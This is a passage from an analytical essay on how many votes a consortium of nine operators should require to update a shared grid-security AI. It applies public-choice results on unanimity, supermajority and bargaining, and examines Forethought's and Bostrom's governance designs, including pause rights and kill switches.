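The second column gives a party's chance of losing if each of nine parties is equally likely to vote either way. The third column shows how many times worse getting an unwanted update must be than missing a wanted one for each threshold to give the lowest average loss.

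| Threshold | Chance of being on the losing side | Best if an unwanted update is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 36% | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| 6 of 9 | 39% | 1.25 to 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 45% | 2 to 3.5 |
| 8 of 9 | 48% | 3.5 to 8 |
| 9 of 9 | 50% | more than 8 |

Unanimity is best only when a single objector's loss from a change is more than eight times what each of the other eight loses by going without it. A factor of eight seems far too high for a routine patch, but it may be too low for permission to disconnect equipment. So the theorem makes a good case for simple majority on updates where the two kinds of mistake do about equal harm, but a poor one elsewhere.

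Taylor's proof also assumes that members don't know their future preferences and that they vote independently. Suppose instead that five operators have new equipment and four have old, and that each group always votes together. Simple majority still keeps the average number of defeats across all nine as low as any rule can, but the four lose every contested vote.

### Treating the old version and the new one alike

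In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only method of choosing between two options that meets certain conditions. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, give three: the method treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike (which May called neutrality), and if a vote is tied, one voter's move towards an option is enough to make that option win. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, count four because they list separately the requirement that the method work for every possible set of votes.

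Munger and Vanberg use an example with five voters to show how a threshold above a simple majority breaks neutrality. The rule requires two-thirds to replace the status quo. Three voters prefer the alternative and two prefer the status quo, so the status quo stays. If all five voters reversed their preferences, a neutral rule would also reverse the result, but under this rule the status quo would still stay.

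Munger and Vanberg quote the political scientist Anthony McGann, who argues that a rule that privileges the status quo also privileges the voters who like it more than others do. All nine operators have the same veto, but it most benefits the operator that is happiest with the AI as it is.

Neutrality between versions of an AI may not be desirable, since it seems fair to ask more of a new version than of one with a record in operation. But unanimity protects whichever version is running, even if it has the shorter record. If all nine operators approve an update on Monday and eight of them regret it on Friday, the ninth can keep the new version in place, because restoring the well-tested old version now takes nine votes.

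May's theorem covers only choices between two options, as Goodin and List point out. If the operators have three versions to choose from, one majority may prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. Simple majority then produces no winner unless a further rule sets the order of voting.

### How much each rule freezes

Many decisions about an AI are a matter of degree. Five parties might have to set a shared system's level of caution, such as how sure it must be of an attack before it disconnects anything. Their preferred levels are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and each party prefers whatever is closer to its own level.

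Under unanimity, any status quo from 2 to 9 is frozen. The first party will object to raising the level because that moves it away from what they want, and the last party will object to lowering it for the same reason. With a threshold of four of five, the others can overrule one objector, so only levels from 4 to 6 are frozen, and under simple majority only 5 is frozen.

Now suppose attackers learn to trick the AI into disconnecting healthy equipment, and each party's preferred level rises by 3 points, to 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12.

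| Rule | Frozen levels before | Frozen levels after | Can a status quo of 5 change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 to 9 | 5 to 12 | No |
| Four of five | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 | Yes |
| Three of five | 5 only | 8 only | Yes |

Under unanimity the level stays the same, even though every party has become more cautious by the same amount, because the least cautious party has only now come to prefer the existing level. If a change needs only four of the five votes, any proposal above 5 and below 9 can pass.

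A larger shock would eventually lead to a change, but a small one. If every preference had risen by 4 instead of 3, the least cautious party would want a level of 6 and would accept a rise from 5 to anything below 7, while the middle party would want 9. Unanimity therefore delays the response to new circumstances and then limits its size.

Dougherty and Edward (2005), in *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, used a similar one-dimensional model to test the standard claim that unanimity is better at finding outcomes nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. They found that when proposals arrive at random, majority rule is almost always better at reaching such outcomes. For the original five parties, these outcomes are the levels from 2 to 9. Suppose the AI starts at 0 and somebody proposes a random level between 0 and 10. A majority will approve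 any such level, so the chance of landing between 2 and 9 on the first try is 70 per cent. Under unanimity, the party at 2 rejects anything above 4, so the chance is only 20 per cent. Parties that choose their proposals carefully would do better than this under unanimity.

### Approval rates and the size of the group

Unanimity can block most updates even if no party is especially difficult. If nine operators each independently approve 90 per cent of updates, a unanimity rule passes only 39 per cent of them. Requiring eight approvals would pass 77 per cent, and requiring seven would pass 95 per cent. For unanimity to pass 95 per cent, each operator would have to approve 99.4 per cent. With twenty operators that each approve 90 per cent, unanimity passes 12 per cent.

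Rae applies the same arithmetic to harm. If each of n people has an independent chance p of being harmed by a change, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a thousand people and a 1 per cent chance of harm to each, the chance that nobody is harmed is about one in 23,000.

For the nine operators, tolerating one refusal brings the largest single improvement. Flater calls such a rule "unanimity minus a constant" and could not find a definitive example of an organisation that uses it.

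These figures depend on operators voting independently. Operators that read the same test report will tend to vote the same way, and if they always did, 90 per cent of updates would pass under any threshold. The approval rate may also depend on the voting rule. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, point out that a party might be more willing to consent under unanimity, to avoid being the one that blocks a proposal. Buchanan and Tullock expected the opposite, because a party with a veto has more to gain by refusing.

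Engineers can also revise a rejected update and resubmit it. If the approval rates stay the same on every attempt, an update needs 2.6 attempts on average under unanimity and 1.06 under a seven-of-nine rule. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, model a committee that considers one proposal after another, without controlling what comes next, until one passes. They find that in large committees a well-chosen majority rule beats unanimity, because a proposal that suits everybody takes too long to find. The best threshold balances a quicker decision against the risk of settling for a poor proposal. How much the extra attempts matter for a shared AI depends on the delay and work each one adds. An hour's delay to a security fix is tolerable, but a new round of safety testing in nine countries may not be.

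### Why parties block temporary changes

An update that passes becomes the new status quo, and undoing it takes just as many approvals. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) show that this gives parties a reason to vote against changes they want.

Their 2011 working paper explains the idea with public spending. In a recession, every party in a legislature may want the government to spend more. But fiscal conservatives expect their opponents to veto a return to lower spending once the economy recovers, so they may refuse the increase. In a boom, the supporters of spending have the same reason to refuse cuts.

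Two grid operators could get stuck in the same way. Suppose both must agree before their AI enters or leaves a restricted mode, in which a human engineer approves every action. A wave of attacks makes restricted mode worth 3 to each operator this month. Once the attacks stop, the first would like to stay in restricted mode, while the second would lose 1 a month from it. If the second expects to wait a year for the first's consent to leave, agreeing means gaining 3 now and losing 12 later. It therefore votes no, and both go through the attacks without the protection they wanted.

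When each party expects the other to block more often, the status quo lasts longer, so having the right one in place matters more and both parties block even more often. In a numerical example with two patient parties, Dziuda and Loeper report that preferences conflict about a third of the time but votes conflict more than three-quarters of the time. Under certain conditions the parties never agree on anything. This can happen even when their preferences are almost identical, if they care enough about the future.

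The number of approvals required determines whose consent is decisive. If five parties prefer levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, a change under unanimity needs the consent of both the party at 2 and the party at 9. Under a four-of-five rule, it needs the consent of the parties at 4 and 6, which have less reason to fear each other. Under simple majority, the party at 5 decides in both directions. Because that party can reverse a temporary change as easily as it made it, it can judge each proposal by current circumstances, and the bias disappears.

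A rule that makes a safeguard easy to add and hard to remove can backfire for the same reason. In another of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, two of three parties can replace policy L with policy R, but all three must agree to go back. Under simple majority in both directions, L would be in force 69 per cent of the time. The lopsided rule would reduce that to 55 per cent if the parties considered each vote in isolation. But parties that look ahead are so afraid of getting stuck with R that they keep L in force 99.96 per cent of the time. If R were a new safety restriction on a shared AI, a rule meant to protect it would almost entirely prevent its adoption.

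The parties in this model reason perfectly about an endless future, and they cannot pay each other. Real delegates probably don't look as far ahead, which would make them block less. An expiry date on each change also removes the motive to block, since nobody then needs a partner's consent to end the change.

### Whether the majority could pay the objector

Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, objects to Buchanan and Tullock on their own terms. As Miller and Vanberg summarise the argument, unanimity can block a project that brings large benefits to a majority and small losses to a minority. Someone who is equally likely to end up in any position, and who cares only about the average result, would want every such project to go ahead and so would not choose unanimity.

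Miller and Vanberg answer, much as Wicksell would have, that the majority could compensate the minority. In the example of the five parties whose level of caution is frozen, suppose each party loses 1 for every point between the actual level and the one it prefers. If the level rises from 5 to 8 after the attacks, the least cautious party loses 3 and the other four gain 10 in total. The four can pay the objector 3 and still be 7 better off. When parties can compensate each other, the status quo stays frozen only if they fail to strike a bargain.

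Negotiations over compensation may well fail. Parisi and Klick (2003), in *The Disunity of Unanimity*, find that when payments are possible but negotiating them is costly, unanimity can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle. If negotiation cost nothing, the voting rule would not affect the outcome. An objector also has a motive to exaggerate its losses. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, show that when only the objector knows how much a change would harm it, voting "no" under unanimity can bring it a better offer in the next round, while under majority rule the same vote can get it left out of the deal. Compensation therefore answers Guttman's objection in principle, but how far it does so in practice depends on how well real parties bargain.

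Tullock (1975) replied to Rae in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*, citing research on "Pareto optimal redistribution", meaning transfers that leave the givers better off too, for example because they dislike seeing others in need. By that reasoning, the owner of twenty-seven fur coats might give one up willingly. Tullock also observes that most redistribution in modern welfare states goes from some members of the middle class to others, and relatively little from the rich to the poor. If so, abolishing the owner's veto would not reliably feed the sick child, since the majority could take the coat and keep it. Five operators that can overrule the other four might use that power to protect the most exposed grid or to shift their own costs onto it.

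### By what standard to judge the status quo

Munger and Vanberg take seriously the charge that unanimity favours the status quo. But they say that critics who call the status quo illegitimate, or a change to it an improvement, need a "measuring stick" that does not depend on agreement, and that this is hard to supply. Buchanan doubted that one existed. In an exchange of letters in 1975, he asked what entitled social scientists to impose their private values as criteria for change, when each person's values should count equally.

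This reply is stronger for some updates than for others. The operators may have no common standard for deciding how much privacy a shared AI should give up for better detection, because that is a question of values. But engineers can test whether an attacker can use a known hole to take over the system. If they show that this is possible, the eight operators in the opening example have evidence against the status quo that doesn't rest on their own preferences, although the ninth can still dispute who should bear the cost of the fix.

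Other questions of fact can't be answered until somebody tries the new version. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to the status quo can prevent a society from learning whether an innovation is any good, and he explores decision procedures for trying different options side by side. The operators could, for example, run new weights on two of the nine grids and compare the results. If one objector can veto even the trial, the group may never find out whether the objection was justified.

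Munger and Vanberg also quote Buchanan and his co-author Geoffrey Brennan, who argue that stability is valuable because people use rules to predict what others will do, so every change to the rules destroys information. Operators that train their engineers around the AI's current behaviour have a similar reason to resist frequent changes. This supports making changes less often, but a veto doesn't ensure that the changes it stops are the least useful ones.

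A new consortium has one advantage over a state, whose citizens mostly inherit rules they never approved. All nine operators would have consented to the AI's first configuration when they joined. On Buchanan's view, this makes the starting point legitimate, and a veto then protects something everyone accepted. But the operators consented based on what they knew at the time. Three years later, with new kinds of attack and perhaps new members, one operator's veto may keep in force a configuration that the other eight would no longer choose.

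## The case for different thresholds for different updates

A veto is most useful when it stops a change that could black out a city, and most harmful when it blocks a security fix. People who take the middle position would therefore keep something close to a veto for changes that could ruin a party, and let other changes pass with the approval of fewer parties.

### Two categories of decision

Buchanan and Tullock separate collective decisions by how much they could harm a member who loses the vote. Some decisions change rights, above all property rights, that the community has already defined and accepted. A member who could lose a house or a business through such a decision will accept slow negotiations to keep a say in it.

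Most of what governments do is less threatening. Buchanan and Tullock's examples include schooling, police protection and the control of fire hazards. Everyone is worse off if each household handles these alone, and losing an occasional vote on them does little harm, so a moderate threshold works best. Buchanan and Tullock think a group needs two or more rules, with the right number depending on how much it gains from using the same rule for many decisions. In their terms, a group that decides everything by a single rule has no constitution in the normal sense.

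For a shared AI, the nearest thing to property rights is its core values, the principles it follows whatever anyone tells it to do. One such principle might be never to use what it knows about one operator's grid to benefit another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that if a board can change a very capable AI's constitution and settle any case where the constitution is unclear, it controls by default how the AI behaves and what later systems it builds. A party outvoted on a change to the constitution may therefore have lost its say on everything that follows.

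Ordinary retraining is closer to road repair. If the operators retrain their AI on recent attacks every few months, most operators gain a little each time, and they can restore the old weights if something goes wrong. An urgent security fix should harm an outvoted operator even less, and delaying it leaves the AI exposed while attackers are active.

A group can also reduce the harm a vote can do and then accept a lower threshold. Buchanan and Tullock suggest laws that apply to everyone alike and charges that make people pay for the services they use. The operators could agree that no retrained version may perform worse than the old one on any member's grid. They could also make whoever orders a retraining run pay for it. The party in the earlier example that gained 30 from a run costing 90 would then stop ordering such runs, whatever the threshold.

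### The nine-party example again

In the original example, each further approval reduced a party's expected harm by 10 units, and the best threshold was six of nine. The table keeps the same decision costs and adds two cases, one with five times as much expected harm and one with a fifth as much. The labels are guesses about which kind of update each case fits.

| Threshold | Total cost, core values (50 per approval) | Total cost, ordinary retraining (10) | Total cost, urgent fixes (2) |
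|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 302 | 62 | 14 |
| 4 of 9 | 254 | 54 | 14 |
| 5 of 9 | 208 | 48 | 16 |
| 6 of 9 | 166 | 46 | 22 |
| 7 of 9 | 132 | 52 | 36 |
| 8 of 9 | 114 | 74 | 66 |
| 9 of 9 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

For core values, eight of nine is best and unanimity comes second. Requiring the ninth approval reduces expected harm by 50 but adds 64 in decision costs. Flater's closest practical example of a rule that tolerates exactly one refusal comes from an unsourced claim that some larger clubs require two black balls to reject a candidate.

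For urgent fixes, thresholds of three and four out of nine tie for the lowest cost. High decision costs favor the same thresholds as low expected harm, because the best threshold depends only on the ratio between the two. If the expected harm stayed at 10 per approval but every decision cost were five times higher, three and four would tie again.

In this example, if the operators had to use one rule for all three kinds of update, and each kind mattered equally, the best threshold would be seven of nine, with a combined cost of 220. Using eight for core values, six for retraining and five for fixes lowers the combined cost to 176.

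Some of the saving disappears if a change to core values gets through as a security fix, because deciding it with five votes costs 208 instead of 114. On these numbers, separate thresholds still beat a single rule unless nearly half of all changes to core values are mislabelled this way. But this assumes that the mislabelled changes are typical. A party that cheats will mislabel the changes its partners would most want to stop, so the real margin is smaller.

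Some updates are easy to sort and others are very hard. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for a blockchain whose voters can change its voting rules, includes the question of which limits software can enforce and which need human judgement. Software can check that withdrawals from a common treasury stay below a cap, but a person has to judge whether a proposal fits the community's goals. Software can likewise check whether an update adds to the list of equipment an AI may control, but it can't yet reliably detect whether new weights have changed the AI's values. If the operators treated every update as a change to core values until somebody showed otherwise, much ordinary retraining would need eight votes.

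### Thresholds below a majority

A threshold of three or four for urgent fixes again lets separate groups give opposite orders. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) mentions two cases where this problem does not arise. The decision may be irreversible, such as declaring war or giving a professor tenure, or whoever controls the agenda may never put the reversal to a vote.

For security fixes, the simplest remedy is to require five votes. This raises the cost in the example from 14 to 16, which seems worthwhile to keep the AI from flipping back and forth. The other remedy is to let a small group act but require a larger group to reverse the action, which makes sense only when a mistaken action does little harm.

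### Few to pause, many to extend

A pause might qualify for a lower threshold. The nine operators could let any three of them suspend the AI's permission to disconnect equipment, while requiring eight to grant it a new permission. The thresholds differ because a mistaken pause would interrupt service for some days, while a mistaken extension could do damage that no later vote can undo.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way to build such a right into the hardware. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres run only as long as enough messages arrive. With nine keys and a minimum of seven messages, any three countries can stop the system by withholding theirs, while a minimum of four means that six countries must do so. Bostrom's example is close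 to the second case, since no country can stop the data centres alone but any two-thirds of them can. The mechanism is meant to help foreign countries resist a US government seizure of the company, but a group worried about safety could also use it.

The main objection is that a right to pause also gives its holder holdout power, possibly more than a veto does. Suppose the AI is worth 100 a month to the group and an update would raise that to 110. A party with a veto over the update can threaten to withhold the extra 10 a month, while a party that can pause the AI on its own can threaten to withhold the full 100.

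Requiring three parties to call a pause weakens the threat a good deal, because the other six need to win back only one of them to end it. The requirement helps less if the three have a lasting common interest, such as the same equipment supplier. A time limit on pauses also helps. If a pause lasted three days and then needed five votes to continue, three operators could hold up service for only a few days, provided they could not call another pause. But if lifting a pause took eight votes, some operators might refuse to call one they wanted because they feared being unable to end it, as in Dziuda and Loeper's model.

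Pausing the AI can also be unsafe. If three operators could switch off the whole AI, they could leave all nine grids without their protection against intruders, perhaps during an attack. It seems better to let the operators suspend particular permissions, so that the AI stops disconnecting equipment but continues to raise alarms.

### The rule for changing the rule

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed the support of two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, a proposal to lower it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote. Barbera and Jackson use this case to show why a high threshold gives little protection if a lower one is enough to change it. If the operators need eight votes to change the AI's core values but only five to rewrite the voting rules, five operators can lower the first threshold to five and then change the core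 values.

Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules a group would keep if its members could vote on them. Each member has some probability of favouring any given change, independently of the others. A member scores 1 when the group's decision matches its wishes and 0 otherwise, and prefers the threshold with the highest expected score for itself. A threshold of k votes is *self-stable* if no alternative threshold has the support of k or more members, so the group would never vote to replace it.

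If all members are equally likely to favour change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even for a cautious group, such as nine operators who each favour only 1 per cent of updates, because, as in Taylor's proof, each operator gets its way most often when the larger side wins.

Members can vote to abandon simple majority rule when some favour updates much more often than others. Suppose seven of nine operators favour almost every update and the other two favour almost none. If exactly four operators support an update, all four almost certainly belong to the seven. Each of the seven therefore has about a 4 in 7 chance of being one of the four, and would like four votes to be enough. The seven will lower the threshold from five to four if changing the voting rule takes six or seven votes, but they can't if it takes eight.

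Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five members would lower the threshold from three to two, and the remaining two could then raise it back to three. This loop depends on a threshold below a majority. Barbera and Jackson prove that a group that rules out such thresholds always has at least one self-stable threshold among the rest.

A separate amendment threshold is a more general solution. In the model, a constitution that requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity to change that rule is self-stable for every group. If the group has an odd number of members, it can set the amendment threshold one vote below unanimity and still be self-stable. Nine operators could therefore require five votes for ordinary updates and eight for amendments, so that no single operator could block an amendment. If they lowered the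 amendment threshold below eight, the constitution would not be self-stable for some groups of nine. In the published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barbera and Jackson call constitutions that use the same rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic".

Their results are about which rules last, and they say explicitly that they are not ranking constitutions by merit. The scoring also counts an unwanted update and a missed one as equally bad. Like Taylor's theorem, it therefore gives no reason to decide core values by five votes.

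### When only simple majority maintains itself

Some groups have no separate amendment rule. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies these groups with blockchain organisations in mind, where token holders vote. A rule is *self-maintaining* if the group, voting under that rule, never replaces it.

Gafni finds that simple majority is the only self-maintaining threshold if the following conditions hold:

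- Every party has one vote, and the number of parties is odd.
- The parties all believe that each of them is equally likely to favour any future proposal, independently of the others.
- A party that is indifferent between the old rule and the new one votes for the old one.
- The parties compare only the two rules in front of them, without asking what further changes might follow.

The common probability of favouring a proposal can be anything strictly between zero and one. Working out Gafni's theorems for nine parties shows that the other conditions matter a great deal.

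| What the parties believe about future votes | How indifferent parties vote | Thresholds that maintain themselves |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely to favour a proposal, independently | For the old rule | 5 of 9 only |
| At least one shared belief makes the rule stable | Either way | 4 of 9 to 9 of 9 |
| The rule must be stable under every shared belief | For the old rule | None |
| The rule must be stable under every shared belief | Either way | None |

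So a group can get stuck with almost any threshold, including unanimity, if its members have suitable expectations. And no threshold is safe against every change in those expectations. (In a group of three, simple majority is, provided indifferent parties vote for the old rule.)

Equal votes matter most. Suppose parties may also vote to give some members more power than others, and indifferent parties may vote either way. If every party is equally likely to vote yes or no, a dictatorship is then the only self-maintaining rule. Under any other rule, a coalition large enough to change it can always find a new one that none of its members minds, and that some prefer if the coalition has at least three members. This result depends heavily on indifferent parties being willing to vote for the change. If they vote for the old rule instead, a few other concentrated arrangements survive, such as a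 majority vote among three of the members. The result is still a reason for a consortium that already weights votes by investment to put the weights under a separate and stricter amendment rule.

Gafni doubts that such a rule would hold. Whoever wins ordinary votes controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the stricter rule ineffective. Five operators that can't change the AI's core values could still refuse to pay for tests of whether it follows them.

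Even so, Gafni proves that simple majority in an odd-sized group, with unanimity required to change it, is self-maintaining under every shared belief. Higher thresholds for ordinary updates lack this protection. Suppose the nine operators form three groups of three, and each update helps two groups and hurts the third, with the groups taking turns being hurt. If seven votes are needed, no update passes, so each operator gets its way only on the third of updates that would hurt it. If six are enough, every update passes and each operator gets its way two-thirds of the time. All nine would therefore vote to lower the threshold to six, even if changing it required unanimity. They would keep the higher threshold only if an unwanted update hurt them more than twice as much as a wanted one helped.

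### Why unanimity is hard to leave

Replacing a unanimity rule usually takes a unanimous vote. Barbera and Jackson give the example of the draft European constitution, which would have let governments move a policy area from unanimity to qualified majority, but only if they all agreed.

The model also shows which operator would refuse to lower the threshold. Lowering it from nine to eight changes the result only when exactly eight operators support an update, so each operator's choice depends on how likely it is to be the lone objector in those cases. If all nine favour 95 per cent of updates, each would be the lone objector in one in nine of those cases and a supporter in the rest, so all would gladly give up their vetoes.

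Now suppose that eight operators favour 95 per cent of updates and the ninth favours only 60 per cent. When only one operator objects to an update, it is the ninth about 61 per cent of the time. The ninth operator gets its way more often with a veto, so it refuses to move to eight of nine or any lower threshold. It would agree to eight of nine only if it favoured more than about 70 per cent of updates. Unanimity is therefore easy to abandon when objections are spread evenly but hard to abandon when one operator makes most of them, even though that is when the others most want to abandon it.

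Parties sometimes give up a veto voluntarily. Gafni quotes a European law textbook by Paul Craig and Gráinne de Búrca, according to which Britain's Conservatives accepted the loss of a veto because unanimity was holding up the market liberalisation they wanted. But a party content with the status quo has no such reason, so the others would have to pay it, leave, or set up a new arrangement without it.

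A group can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing at the start that its rules are temporary. Forethought recommends an interim arrangement for an international AI project, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. Its draft treaty requires members to make definitive arrangements within five years of building artificial general intelligence, or by 2045 if that is sooner. A deadline forces members to negotiate, but if the old rules stay in force when the talks fail, members who prefer those rules can still wait out the deadline.

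### Who could block what in Forethought's design

Forethought's draft treaty sorts decisions into two categories, much as Buchanan and Tullock recommend. Major decisions include which laboratory builds the AI, what limits apply to its constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any amendment to the treaty. The United States can veto any of these and decide everything else alone.

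If a major decision required the agreement of six of the nine founders, any four of them could block it together. The draft treaty has no such condition, so the eight founders other than the United States have much less protection than one might expect. The United States has 52 per cent of the equity and needs two-thirds for a major decision. It could get there with nearly all of the other founders' 15 per cent, but it could also draw on the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing and the 23 per cent that is for sale.

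Companies may buy some of that 23 per cent, but their shares carry no votes. If the two-thirds threshold counts only voting shares, company purchases would increase the weight of everyone else's. Once companies held 22 per cent of the equity, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two-thirds. It could then change the AI's constitution, or the treaty itself, without any other votes. The founders' condition would prevent this, so leaving it out of the final text would be a serious mistake.

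The founders' physical controls are stronger than their votes. If technically feasible, the AI's weights would be encrypted and split among the founders so that decrypting them would require six of the nine to agree. Every founding country's leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each country could use them alone, one with 2 per cent of the votes could shut down the whole project, even though it could not block a minor decision by voting. Forethought wants the switches as a defence against the United States taking full control, but concedes that the United States might not accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own. A holdout could then threaten to destroy only roughly what it had contributed.

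Forethought also wants fixed voting shares, because a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. It acknowledges that the shares could become very disproportionate over time. The United States could veto any vote to correct them.

### Who could block what in Bostrom's model

Bostrom would let one or more companies develop the AI and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. The protection comes from property rights and from what Bostrom calls a kind of "dual veto", which splits power between the company and its host government. The company decides what to build and sell, and the government can forbid it to develop or deploy a system.

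One half of this veto is stronger than the other. Bostrom notes that the United States can already force companies to accept and prioritise government orders under the Defense Production Act. In the full version of the model, the government would promise not to nationalise the company but would keep its power to regulate.

Shareholders' power depends on which shares they hold. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and a possible limit of 20 per cent on any one country's holding. If a company had 900,000 shares of the lowest class, 99,000 of the middle class and 1,000 of the highest, the highest class would make up 0.1 per cent of the shares but carry 35 per cent of the votes. A country that reached the 20 per cent limit by buying only the lowest class would have 7 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely,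 but also suggests reserving the highest class for key parties as founder shares.

Bostrom doesn't set a separate threshold for each kind of update. His model relies on executives for fast-moving decisions because regulators would be too slow, and he compares these executives to field commanders. This suits urgent fixes, since one named decision-maker can act at once without the risk of two people giving conflicting orders. Relying on executives is harder to defend for changes to core values, because an executive could change the AI before any shareholder or government had a chance to object.

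A foreign government could keep an unwanted version out of its own market, put diplomatic pressure on the United States, or sue if the company had a legally binding public mission. None of these would reliably stop the company from deploying the version elsewhere. If the data centres used shared keys, enough countries acting together could halt them, but blocking a single update this way would mean stopping the whole system.

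## How a veto becomes bargaining power

Defenders of unanimity expect vetoes to lead to fair terms, because no party has to accept a bad deal. Critics expect parties to use their vetoes to extract payments, which wastes time and blocks good updates.

### Consent as a monopoly

Under unanimity, each party has a monopoly over its own consent, which Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource". If an update would gain nine grid operators 90 in total, each operator's signature is worth the full 90 to the group, because without it they get nothing. If the rule required only eight of the nine signatures, the last operator's signature would be worth nothing once the other eight had signed. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected the most stubborn and apparently unreasonable parties to do best under unanimity.

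The effort each party puts into getting a bigger share creates nothing, since whatever one wins another loses. But in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock thought it reasonably certain that rational parties would eventually agree, because a gain remains available until they do. They expected the parties to reach agreement, but slowly and with much effort, and later theorists have found reasons to doubt both parts of that prediction.

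### What a veto is worth when everyone has one

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1989. Several parties have to divide a gain, such as the value of an update. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, and the parties vote on it. If the proposal fails, the gain shrinks to a fraction δ (delta) of its previous size and a new round begins. With δ = 0.9, each failed round reduces the remaining gain by a tenth.

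Miller and Vanberg derive the result for three parties, and the same steps work for any number. Suppose N identical parties are dividing a gain of 1. If a proposal fails, they will have δ to divide in the next round. Each is equally likely to end up in any position, so each expects δ/N. A party therefore accepts an offer of δ/N or more and rejects anything lower. The proposer offers δ/N to as many partners as the rule requires and nothing to the others. With a threshold of k, the proposer needs k − 1 partners and keeps 1 − (k − 1)δ/N.

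With three parties and δ = 0.9, the proposer must give a partner 30 per cent of the gain to win its vote. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both partners' votes and keeps 40 per cent. Under simple majority, it needs only one, so it keeps 70 per cent and the third party gets nothing. With nine parties, the proposer must give 10 per cent for each vote. It keeps 20 per cent under unanimity. If six of nine votes are enough, it keeps 50 per cent and three parties get nothing.

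With full information, the theory predicts that the first proposal passes under both rules, so unanimity causes no delay. The proposer knows the lowest offer each partner will accept and has no reason to go below it, and a partner who refuses gains nothing by waiting. The power to withhold consent is worth only 30 per cent, because a party that refuses also suffers from the delay and will face the same vetoes in the next round.

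Before a proposer is chosen at random, each of the three parties expects a third of the gain under either rule. Unanimity only makes the result more predictable, which will matter to a government that would have to explain at home why it got nothing. Unanimity also protects the other two parties less when delay destroys more of the gain. If each failed round destroyed half of it, the proposer would keep 67 per cent even under unanimity, so whoever drafts an urgent fix is in a strong position.

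### Who can hold out

A veto is worth much more to a party when no other party has one. In the three-party game under simple majority, a party that alone can block any proposal can expect 73 per cent of the gain, compared with 33 per cent when all three have a veto. Under Forethought's design, the United States would be in roughly the position of the sole veto holder in votes on major decisions.

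Giving every party a veto produces an even division only if the parties are otherwise alike. The table shows what A expects when it differs from B and C in one respect.

| How A differs from B and C | A's expected share, unanimity | A's expected share, simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 33% | 33% |
| Loses 5% of its payoff per failed round instead of 10% | 50% | 32% |
| Would get 40% of the gain if talks collapsed, instead of 10% | 53% | 31% |
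| Can write a plan worth 120, instead of 100 | 75% | 33% |

The second row is about patience. Under unanimity, expected shares are inversely proportional to what each party loses from a failed round, so a party that loses half as much as another can expect twice as large a share. An operator with its own backup system for detecting intruders loses less from delay than its partners, so they will have to give it a larger share.

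In the third row, A has a better outside option, and each failed proposal carries a 10 per cent risk of ending talks for good instead of shrinking the gain. Under unanimity, each party gets what it would have if talks collapsed, plus an equal share of the rest. A University of Nottingham summary of research on these "disagreement values" explains that a high one can hurt a party under majority rule, because the others must offer it more for its vote and so tend to leave it out. Under majority rule, A can expect 31 per cent, which is less than the 40 per cent it would get if talks collapsed. If A could get that 40 per cent by staying out, it would join only if it had a veto.

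The last row follows a model from *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017), which questions the common belief that more inclusive rules lead to more equal outcomes. In the model, the parties differ in how much value their plans can create. Suppose an update is worth 120 if A designs it and 100 if B or C does. Under unanimity, A can block the less valuable plans until its own turn comes, so B has to offer A 72 of its 100 to get A's signature. On average, A collects 80, and B and C about 13 each. Under simple majority, B and C can pass a plan without A, and all three expect about 36.

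So unanimity spreads gains evenly among equal parties, but it can turn a small advantage into a large one when the parties differ. A is only a fifth better than its partners at designing updates, but it ends up with six times as much.

### When nobody knows what the others would accept

In all these examples the first offer passes, but it can fail when a party's lowest acceptable offer is private, as it was for the single objector in the earlier compensation example. With more than one partner, the voting rule also affects how much risk the proposer takes. Say one operator has to divide a gain of 100 with two others, and the least each will accept is either 15 or 40, with equal probability. They have time for only one proposal. Even if both others need 40, the total is 80, so a deal is always possible.

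Under unanimity, offering 40 to both partners always works and leaves the proposer with 20. Offering 40 to one and 15 to the other works half the time and leaves 45, an average of 22.50, so the proposer takes the risk. Under simple majority, the proposer needs only one partner's vote, so it offers 40 to one partner and keeps 60 for certain. No riskier offer has a higher average.

Piazolo and Vanberg analyse a longer, two-round version in which talks may break down after the first refusal. They also find that a proposer under unanimity prefers an offer that has some chance of failing.

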